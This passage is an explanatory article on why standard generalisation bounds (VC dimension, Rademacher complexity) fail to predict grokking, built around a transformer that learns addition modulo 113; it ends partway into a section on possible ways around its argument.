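# Why standard generalisation bounds do not predict grokking, and the explanation from compact algorithms

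## What is delayed generalisation, and what is a generalisation bound?

Grokking, or delayed generalisation, is a pattern in the training of some neural networks. The network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training data early, keeps giving wrong answers on new data for thousands more steps, and then begins to answer new data correctly, without any change to the data or training procedure. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. The training error is the share of these examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training.

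A generalisation bound is a guarantee from statistical learning theory that a trained model's test error is below some limit. The classical bounds are based on two measures of a model's flexibility, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and they have the same value before a network groks as after. A rival explanation is that training gradually comes to favour the more compact of two solutions that both fit the training data.

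### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described the effect in small transformers, the type of network that also underlies large language models. The networks learned tables of binary operations. One such operation is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock, and its table lists every equation of the form "a divided by b equals c". The network trained on a random part of the table and then had to fill in the rest. It received each number as a separate abstract symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes before 6, or that the symbols stand for numbers at all. The network could learn the table's structure only from the equations in the training set.

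When the network trained on half of the division table, its training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-back half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become near-perfect. The loss on the held-back equations, a finer measure than accuracy (defined below), rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. The usual practice of stopping training when the held-back loss gets worse would have ended the run long before the network became accurate on those equations.

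The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on around 25–30% of the data, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40–50% but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training set. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations, the network never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

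Power and colleagues also compared training methods and found that weight decay had the largest effect. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing its size. It more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most of the alternatives. They left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports consistent results from a rerun of their addition task, modulo 97. Without weight decay, training produced a long period of overfitting (low training error, high test error) and then slow generalisation, while every run with weight decay generalised within 6,000 steps. At the strongest setting, the period of overfitting was barely visible.

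*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines grokking by the gap between the step at which training accuracy passes some threshold and the much later step at which test accuracy passes the same threshold. A late improvement alone is therefore not enough. The ratio of the two steps is a rough measure of the delay, and it depends on the threshold chosen (such as 95% or 99%). For the division run, the ratio is about a thousand.

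### A running example: addition modulo 113

Most of what researchers know about the inside of a grokking network comes from one small model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, they used 30% (about 3,830) for training and the rest (about 8,940) for testing.

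The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. AdamW multiplies these two numbers, so weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. A weight that training did not otherwise change would halve in about 700 steps. Each step used all the training pairs (full-batch training), so one step is one epoch, a complete pass through the training data.

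Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and in all five runs, which differed only in their random starting point, memorisation was complete by around epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. In the run that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, test loss fell sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and by the end the network was computing sums with an algorithm built on rotations of a circle. The delay was a factor of about seven, much smaller than in the division run.

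The amount of data mattered here too. When trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the same network generalised straight away. It grokked with between 30% and 50%, and with 10% or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The example is therefore near the lower end of the range in which the network generalises at all.

The network is tiny by current standards but large for its task. We can calculate its number of parameters from the dimensions that Nanda and colleagues give. Each symbol becomes a list of 128 numbers (the embedding), and each of the three positions in the input "a b =" also has its own list. Four attention heads, which move information between positions, have four matrices each. A block of 512 artificial neurons then processes the result, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the output into one score for each possible answer.

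| Component | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (113 numbers and "=") | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention | 4 heads × 4 matrices × 128 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Neurons, with biases | 2 × 128 × 512 + 512 + 128 | 131,712 |
| Unembedding | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,688 |

That makes about 227,000 parameters for 3,830 training pairs, or about 59 adjustable numbers per pair. The network has ample room to store each training answer separately.

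### Perfect accuracy is not zero loss

Nanda and colleagues point out that, contrary to a popular summary of grokking, the network does not reach zero loss before it learns to generalise. The mistake matters because it makes the later change look as if it came from nowhere.

The scores that the network gives to the possible answers are called logits. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer, and accuracy records only whether that answer is right. Training does not work on accuracy directly. It lowers a smoother quantity, the cross-entropy loss, which depends on how far the right answer is ahead. If $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$ and $y$ is the right answer, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of $y$:

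$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Big)$$

Every term in the last sum is positive, so the loss is always above zero. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. A network that puts high probability on wrong answers has a higher loss, so the loss on held-back data can rise while accuracy there stays near chance.

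Once a network gets every training answer right, it can easily keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 higher than that of its only rival, which gives a loss of about 0.0067. Doubling all the logits increases the lead to 10 and reduces the loss to about 0.000045, without changing any answer. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that after networks reach 100% training accuracy, their updates line up strongly with this kind of scaling.

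The one real exception comes from computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers to finite precision, so adding a small enough number to 1 gives exactly 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate that with standard code in 32-bit arithmetic this happens once the right logit leads all the others combined by about 16.6. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the training signal that would raise the right logit. Prieto and colleagues showed that this rounding can stop a network from ever generalising. The running example's final test loss was 0.00000024, which corresponds to a lead of about 15.2. That is fairly close to the 32-bit limit, but Nanda and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, where the limit is about 36.7.

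The weights keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%, and they can change a lot while every training answer stays correct. The loss can still fall if the logits grow, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

### The form of a generalisation bound

Many different functions agree with a given training set. Zhao illustrates this with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these three sums and the rule of addition both fit the examples perfectly, but only the rule gives a reliable answer for 2 + 4.

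A model's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can represent by changing its weights. For the one-layer transformer, this is every function from pairs of numbers to answers that some setting of the 226,688 parameters produces. Some of these functions are right on the 3,830 training pairs but wrong on most of the others, and some compute the sum correctly for every pair. Training found a function of the first kind, then later one of the second.

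A generalisation bound is a theorem about how far test error can exceed training error. In its usual form it holds, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw of $N$ training examples, for every function $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ at once:

$$\text{test error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \text{complexity}(\mathcal{H}, N, \delta)$$

The allowance $\delta$, often 5%, covers the chance that the training examples drawn were very unrepresentative. The complexity term shrinks as the number of examples grows and increases with the richness of the class. The left-hand side is the population error, the probability of a mistake on a fresh random example. Held-back examples normally only estimate this error, but in the running example they are all the remaining pairs, so it can be calculated exactly. A fresh pair drawn from the whole table has a 30% chance of being a training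 pair, so a network with no training mistakes has a population error equal to 70% of its test error.

The awkward part is "every function at once". If somebody wrote down a single function before seeing any data, checking it would be like polling. With 3,830 independent examples and $\delta$ at 5%, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding puts the gap between its error on the sample and its true error at no more than 2.2 percentage points. Training does not work like that. It picks the function after looking at the sample, and picks it because it does well there. The guarantee therefore has to survive a search through the class, and the simplest way to arrange this is to add up the small chances of being misled by each function in turn. For a class with a finite number of functions, written $|\mathcal{H}|$, Zhao derives the complexity term

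$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The logarithm makes the search surprisingly cheap: a million candidate functions raise the 2.2 points only to about 4.8.

A neural network with 226,688 parameters, each a 32-bit number, has up to $2^{7,254,016}$ different settings, far more than a million. Putting that number into the formula with $N$ = 3,830 gives a complexity term of about 25.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the test error is below 2,560%. This bound is uninformative because the error can't exceed 100%.

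This is true but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%, and such a bound is called vacuous. Even a bound just under 100% would be of little use here, because random guessing among 113 answers is wrong 99.1% of the time. Counting parameter settings is a crude measure of a class, since many settings compute the same function, and the classical theory has better measures.

The running example is a difficult case whichever measure one uses. At epochs 1,400 and 14,000, the network has the same architecture, and so the same hypothesis class. At both points it has trained on the same 3,830 pairs and gets all of them right. Yet it fails on most of the other 8,940 pairs at epoch 1,400 and answers nearly all of them correctly at epoch 14,000.

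## How do VC dimension and Rademacher complexity bound the test error?

Counting parameter settings gave a limit of 2,560% because it counts every setting as a separate chance to be misled by the sample. But many settings give the same answers on all the training examples, and we can be misled only by the answers a function gives on the sample. VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension limits how many different sets of answers a class can give on a finite sample. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random answers. Each leads to a class-wide bound, whose complexity term depends on the whole hypothesis class and not on the function training found.

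### Shattering and VC dimension

Suppose every input has one of two labels, plus or minus. A class of functions shatters a set of $N$ points if, for each of the $2^N$ possible labellings, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

The class of intervals on a line has VC dimension 2. Each function in the class labels the points inside some interval plus and all others minus. An interval can contain both of two given points, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters two points. It cannot shatter three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, which makes the labelling plus, minus, plus impossible.

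Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, use straight lines in the plane as their example. Lines with plus on one side and minus on the other can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle. No line can separate the corners of a square if one diagonal pair is plus and the other is minus. Every other arrangement of four points also has some labelling that no line produces, so the VC dimension is 3. In general, linear classifiers with $p$ features have VC dimension $p + 1$.

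That is also their number of parameters ($p$ weights and an offset), but the match does not hold for other classes. Zhao gives the example of a sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency. The wave can oscillate fast enough to produce any labelling of suitably chosen points, so this class has infinite VC dimension.

The dimension matters because it limits the number of labellings on larger samples too. Intervals can label 10 points in only 56 of the 1,024 possible ways, and 100 points in 5,051 of about $10^{30}$. Sauer's lemma generalises this. A class with VC dimension $d$ can label $N$ points in at most

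$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i} \;\le\; N^d + 1$$

ways. Up to $d$ points the count can double with each new point. Beyond that it grows only as a power of $N$, even if the class contains infinitely many functions.

### The VC bound

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, proves the following version of the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in the class satisfies

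$$\text{test error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{N}\ln\frac{2\big((2N)^d+1\big)}{\delta}}$$

The complexity term is of order $\sqrt{d \ln N / N}$, so it becomes small once there are many more examples than dimensions.

For a single function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the training error is more than $\varepsilon$ below the true error at no more than $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up these chances function by function, as for a finite class, fails for an infinite one, and two functions that agree on the whole sample can still have different true errors. The solution is to compare the training sample with a second sample, which nobody has to collect:

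1. Imagine a "ghost sample" of another $N$ examples. A given function's error on it is usually close to its true error. So if some function's training error is $\varepsilon$ below its true error, then at least half the time it is also $\varepsilon/2$ below the function's error on the ghost sample. The chance of being misled is therefore at most twice the chance of a gap of $\varepsilon/2$ between the two samples.
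2. The gap between the samples depends only on how the function labels these $2N$ points. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most $(2N)^d + 1$ labellings to consider.
3. Drawing two samples of $N$ gives the same result as drawing $2N$ examples and splitting them at random. For one fixed labelling, a random split rarely puts many more of the mistakes in one half than in the other. The chance of a gap of $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$.
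4. Adding up over the labellings gives a total chance of at most $2\big((2N)^d+1\big)e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

Better proofs can improve the constants and even remove the factor $\ln N$, but they can't remove the dependence on $d$. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives matching upper and lower bounds of order $\sqrt{(d + \ln(1/\delta))/N}$ for a guarantee that must hold for every data distribution. No such guarantee is possible if $d$ is infinite.

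Seldin illustrates the problem with a hypothesis class that can memorise anything. Suppose a university has $2N$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's number whether their birthday falls on an even or odd day. The hypothesis class contains every possible table of answers. After $N$ students have been seen, some table always fits them perfectly, but its answers for the rest are no better than guesses. At least half of the students are new, and the guesses are wrong half the time, so the expected error is at least 25%.

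Two refinements matter for networks like the one that learned addition modulo 113. The first replaces VC dimension, which covers only two possible answers, with the Natarajan dimension, which covers $k$. Under this definition, a class shatters a set of points if we can choose two different answers for each point so that the class produces every combination of the choices. The upper limit given by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues multiplies this dimension by $\ln k$, which is about 4.7 for 113 answers.

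The other refinement applies when the training error is zero. A function with true error $\varepsilon$ gets $N$ examples right in a row with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Since small $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\varepsilon^2$, this falls far faster than Hoeffding's limit. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) states the resulting bound for a class that contains the true rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with no training mistakes satisfies

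$$\text{test error}(h) \;\le\; \frac{2}{N}\left(d\log_2\frac{2eN}{d} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

The square root has gone, so ten times as much data reduces the limit almost tenfold.

### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension depends on the worst possible arrangement of points. Rademacher complexity uses the points that are actually in the sample. Flip a fair coin for each training input $x_i$ to get a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Then find the function in the class that agrees best with these signs, and average its agreement over all possible coin flips:

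$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_N h(x_N)\big)$$

Here "sup" stands for the best value that the class can reach or approach, and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ for the average over coin flips. This quantity is the empirical Rademacher complexity, called "empirical" because it depends on the sample. For functions with values $\pm 1$, a perfect match scores 1, and agreement on half the points scores 0. A class with one function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average, while a class that shatters the sample has complexity 1.

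Intervals on three separate points come close to that maximum. They match seven of the eight sign patterns. For plus, minus, plus, the best interval gets two signs right and one wrong, for a score of 1/3. Averaging over all eight patterns gives a complexity of $(7 + 1/3)/8$, or about 0.92.

The corresponding bound holds, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every function in the class:

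$$\text{test error}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \hat{R}(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state the bound for general losses, with twice the complexity of the losses in place of $\hat{R}(\mathcal{H})$. When the labels are plus or minus and the loss counts mistakes, the complexity of the losses is half of $\hat{R}(\mathcal{H})$, so the two forms agree. In their second interpretation of the formula, the coin flips divide the sample into a pretend training set and a pretend test set, and the complexity is the largest difference between the two that the class allows, averaged over the random splits.

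The proof uses the same idea, called symmetrisation. Let $\ell_i(h)$ be 1 if $h$ is wrong on the $i$-th training example and 0 if it is right, and let $\ell'_i(h)$ be the same for the $i$-th ghost example. Averaged over samples, the largest gap between true error and training error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_h\big[\text{true} - \text{training}\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\sup_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(\ell'_i(h) - \ell_i(h)\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\sup_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i\big(\ell'_i(h) - \ell_i(h)\big)$$

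The inequality replaces the true error with the error on the ghost sample. The equality holds because the $i$-th training example and the $i$-th ghost example come from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the average. Each swap only changes the sign of one term in the sum, so we can choose each sign by a coin flip. Splitting the last expression into its two halves gives at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

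This proves the bound on average. To get a bound that holds with high probability, note that replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most $1/N$. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the gap is rarely far above its average. By the same argument, the complexity on one sample is rarely far from its average over samples. The corrections for these two deviations make up the last term of the bound.

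Symmetrisation loosens the bound only slightly. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) notes that a reversed version of the argument gives a lower bound on the largest gap between a function's error on a sample and its true error. A large complexity therefore means that some function in the class has a large gap on a typical sample, though it need not be the function that training finds.

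Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The project took more than two years. One difficulty was that the largest gap may not have a well-defined probability when the class is uncountable, which textbooks usually skip. They proved the theorem for countable classes, then identified conditions under which it extends to the continuous families of functions used in practice.

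### What is gained by looking at the data

If the three points in the interval example coincide, every interval gives all three the same label. The best interval then matches the majority of the random signs, and the Rademacher complexity falls from 0.92 to 0.5, while the VC dimension stays at 2. Real data are often repetitive or concentrated in part of the input space, and Rademacher complexity can reflect this but VC dimension can't. Rademacher complexity also applies directly to functions with real-valued outputs, such as scores.

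Rademacher complexity is hard to calculate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that an exact value requires finding the best-fitting function for each of the $2^N$ sign patterns, so one usually has to use an upper bound instead. The simplest is Massart's lemma, which again uses the number of labellings. If the class can label the sample in $m$ ways, its Rademacher complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln m / N}$. Combining this with Sauer's lemma turns the Rademacher bound back into one based on VC dimension, usually with better constants, but the result no longer depends on the data.

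### Limiting the size of the weights

For linear functions, there is a better way. Consider functions $x \mapsto w \cdot x$, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Suppose that the weight vector $w$ has norm at most $B$ and each input has norm at most $R$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. Jakubovitz and colleagues derive the complexity as follows:

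$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{\|w\|\le B} w\cdot\sum_i \sigma_i x_i \;=\; \frac{B}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{B}{N}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\Big\|^2} \;=\; \frac{B}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{BR}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The best weight vector has length $B$ and points in the same direction as the signed sum of the inputs, which gives the second expression. The next step holds because the average of a quantity is at most the square root of its average square. When we expand the square, each product of two different inputs has the factor $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, which averages to zero, so only the squared lengths of the inputs remain. For the same reason, a random walk of $N$ steps of length $R$ typically ends about $R\sqrt{N}$ from its start, rather than $RN$.

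The number of features doesn't appear in the result. With 100,000 examples, $B = 10$ and $R = 1$, the complexity is at most 0.032, whether there are ten features or ten million. A model can therefore have far more parameters than examples and still have low complexity, provided its weights are small.

To turn this into a bound on classification errors, we have to measure the size of the weights relative to the margin, because multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every label unchanged. In general, the margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. For a linear classifier with two labels, it is the score $w \cdot x + b$, with its sign reversed if the right label is negative. Seldin proves a bound in which a training example counts as a mistake unless its margin is at least 1. For inputs of norm at most 1, the complexity term has almost the same form as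 in the VC bound, but with $\|w\|^2 + 1$ (after rounding $\|w\|^2$ up) in place of the dimension.

For a classifier with a million features and 100,000 examples, with $\delta$ at 5%, the VC bound gives a complexity term of about 3,100%. If the classifier gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with $\|w\|^2 = 10$, Seldin's margin bound limits its test error to 10.7%. Researchers have since tried to extend such results to neural networks, where many layers of weights multiply each other.

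### A case where the theory works

Now take a linear classifier with 10 features, so that $d = 11$, and suppose that it makes no mistakes on its training data. With 100,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the VC bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{100{,}000}\Big(\ln 40 + 11\ln 200{,}000\Big)} \approx \sqrt{0.00008 \times 138} \approx 0.105$$

So the test error is below 10.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares this bound with the other two at different sample sizes. The Rademacher figures use Massart's lemma, and the last column assumes that some linear classifier labels every possible input correctly.

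| Training examples | VC bound | Rademacher bound | Bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84% | 48% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 10.5% | 6.0% | 0.35% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.04% |

The choice of constants makes only a modest difference. With the constants from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 theorem, as *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states it, the VC bound for 100,000 examples would be about 9.6%. The theory works here because there are about 9,000 examples for each dimension. If the classifier misclassified, say, 2% of its training examples, the first two bounds would rise by two percentage points and the last would no longer apply.

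### What the bounds promise

Theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence: as the sample grows, the largest gap between training error and true error in the whole class shrinks towards zero. Since the guarantee covers every function at once, it doesn't matter how one chooses among them. One could train the classifier with any algorithm, stop at any point, or pick the weights by hand after studying the data. The main conditions are that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that new examples come from the same one. (For the addition table, where the training pairs are drawn without repeats, Hoeffding's inequality still holds.)

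Because the bound covers every function in the class, it has to allow for the worst one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that both VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise the size of the whole hypothesis class. The bound is therefore an upper limit on the test error, not an estimate of it. The VC bound for the classifier in the example would be 10.5% even if its true error were 0.01%. Counting the classifier's mistakes on 10,000 held-out examples would give an estimate of the true error to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

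The bounds also don't guarantee a low training error or help to choose a class of functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with numbers modulo 19. Suppose the training examples match 4 with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11. Both $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ fit these examples, but for the input 0 they predict 0 and 9. The first rule belongs to the class $ax + b$, and the second to the class $x^3 - 4x^2 + ax + b$. Each class has 361 members, so a bound based on class size treats them equally. If the true rule is $f(x) = x$, the second class will usually fit larger samples badly, and the bound will correctly predict that it does badly on new data too. Preferring the first class in advance requires some assumption about which rules are likely, and the theory doesn't supply one.

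The bounds also do not include the number of training steps, the learning rate or the strength of weight decay, so they give no estimate of how long training will take to find a function with low test error.

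## Why do these bounds give the same answer before and after the network generalises?

The linear classifier had about 9,000 training examples for each dimension, but the transformer that learned addition modulo 113 had about 59 parameters for each example, and its VC bound is far above 100%. A better estimate of the transformer's complexity would not solve the problem, because any bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the sample and the training error has the same value at epoch 1,400, when the network has memorised its training pairs, as at epoch 14,000, when it has generalised.

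### The VC bound for the running example

Without its constants, the complexity term of the VC bound is $\sqrt{d \ln N / N}$. If the number of parameters stands in for the dimension $d$, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{226{,}688 \times \ln 3{,}830}{3{,}830}} \approx \sqrt{59.2 \times 8.25} \approx 22$$

The bound therefore guarantees only that the test error is below about 2,200%, which is vacuous because error cannot exceed 100%. This figure is rough because it leaves out constants. Seldin's version includes them and gives about 6,500%, and a proper treatment of 113 possible answers would use the Natarajan dimension. Even without the constants, the bound would fall below 100% only with about 3.4 million examples, and the whole addition table has 12,769.

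The parameter count is a reasonable stand-in for what such an architecture can do in general. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show that a transformer with $W$ parameters, $L$ layers and inputs of length $T$ has a VC dimension of at most order $LW\log(TW)$, and that some architectures come close to this limit. So the parameter count is more likely to be too low than too high. Their proof covers "hard" attention, in which each position reads only from the highest-scoring positions. The running example uses softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions, and Yang and colleagues expect the dimension to grow faster there. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) treats the softmax case by bounding the number of separate pieces that certain surfaces in parameter space can have.

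These results allow any real vectors as inputs, but the running example has only the 12,769 pairs in the table, so a class cannot shatter more than that. Even with $d$ = 12,769, the complexity term is about 5.2, or 520%, so the bound is still vacuous.

The sharper bound for zero training error is no more useful. If a class can label the 3,830 training examples and 3,830 ghost examples in every possible way, this bound on the error rate is just over 400%, even with only two possible answers.

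The formula also does not predict when the network will generalise. For training sets of 20%, 30% and 60% of the table, it gives values of about 26, 22 and 16. Yet the network failed to generalise with 20%, grokked with 30% and generalised straight away with 60%.

### Networks that fit random labels

Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs, so it could in principle be much lower than these figures suggest. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that it is not much lower for standard image classifiers. They trained each network twice with the same architecture and training settings, once on the true labels and once with a random label for each image. Random labels have nothing to do with the images, so no network can learn to predict them for new images.

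Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories. The table gives the results without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The last two rows show plain networks, one with three layers of 512 neurons and the other with one such layer.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
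|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network fitted the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on new images. Fitting them took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, the networks fitted those too. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

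The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. A bigger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, and still reached 91.2% with weight decay and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). However, AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10 when trained with weight decay.

The experiment almost directly measures Rademacher complexity. Suppose there are two labels, plus and minus, and training finds a function that matches a share $a$ of the random signs. Its agreement with the signs is $a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$, and the best function in the class does at least as well. A perfect fit therefore gives 1, the largest possible value, and a fit of 99.34% gives 0.987.

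The complexity is an average over all sign patterns, and one training run tests only one of them. But changing a single sign changes the best agreement by at most $2/N$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. With 50,000 images, the chance that one pattern gives a value more than 0.02 above the average is less than one in 20,000. The experiments used more than two labels, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for related problems with two. With a complexity of 1 and zero training error, the Rademacher bound is still above 100%. It is 107% for 3,830 examples and $\delta$ at 5%.

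Fitting a few random labellings does not prove that a class shatters the sample, which would require fitting all of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a theorem: a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can produce any outputs on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ features. The construction is simple:

1. Project the inputs onto a line so that they land at $n$ different points.
2. Give each input its own neuron, with a threshold just below that input's point. The neuron is active only for that input and the ones further along the line.
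3. The output for the first input now depends on one output weight, the output for the second on two, and so on. Set the weights one after another to get the desired outputs.

For the CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has. The construction needs one neuron per training example, so it does not directly cover the transformer in the running example, which has 512 neurons. However, small transformers also memorise modular addition tables with random answers.

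Both sides of the debate about learning theory now accept that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail this test, but they disagree about how much that matters. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues republished the paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and proposed the experiment as a test for any measure of generalisation, because a measure that is the same for true and random labels can't be a good one. Wilson replies that nothing here requires new theory. A Gaussian process, an older method that is not a neural network, shows the same behaviour on partly randomised CIFAR10 labels. Some long-established bounds also pass the test because they give each function its own penalty, which is lower for functions with a short description. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* is more pessimistic about the classical programme, but it limits its criticism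 to measures that depend only on the hypothesis class and on data-independent properties of the training algorithm.

### The same inputs give the same bound

For the running example, a short proof shows that class-wide bounds are uninformative, and it doesn't require an estimate of any complexity. We can write every class-wide bound in the form

$$\text{true error}(h) \;\le\; B\big(\mathcal{H},\, S,\, \delta,\, \text{training error}(h)\big)$$

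where $S$ is the training sample. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, call such bounds uniform. Let $h_1$ be the network at epoch 1,400 and $h_2$ the network at epoch 14,000.

1. Both networks belong to the same class, trained on the same sample, and have zero training error. So $B$ has the same value for both.
2. If the bound is valid for $h_1$, then $B$ is at least as large as the true error of $h_1$.
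3. So the limit on the error of $h_2$ is also at least as large as the true error of $h_1$, however small the error of $h_2$ really is.

At epoch 1,400 the network gets most of the held-back pairs wrong. Its true error is 70% of its test error, so the true error is above 35%, and it would be 69% if the network were guessing on those pairs. No valid class-wide bound can therefore guarantee that the final network's error is below 35%, although that error is close to zero.

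| | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| True error | above 35% | close to 0% |
| VC bound, $d$ = 226,688, without constants | 2,200% | 2,200% |
| VC bound, $d$ = 12,769, without constants | 520% | 520% |
| Bound for zero training error, two answers | 400% | 400% |
| Rademacher bound, if the complexity is 1 | 107% | 107% |

A bound with $\delta$ at 5% may fail on one sample in twenty, so the proof alone does not rule out a lower bound for which this sample is an exception. But such a bound would have to fail on every sample on which the network memorises first. Nanda and colleagues saw memorisation come first with training sets of different sizes and with another modulus, 109. Memorising first is the normal outcome in this setting, so the bound would fail on far more than one sample in twenty.

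### Possible ways around the argument

The training error is the same at both epochs, but the training loss is slightly lower after the network generalises. Nanda and colleagues observed this and had expected it, because the generalising solution needs smaller weights for the same loss, which lets training with weight decay settle at a lower loss. Could a bound based on the loss use this difference?

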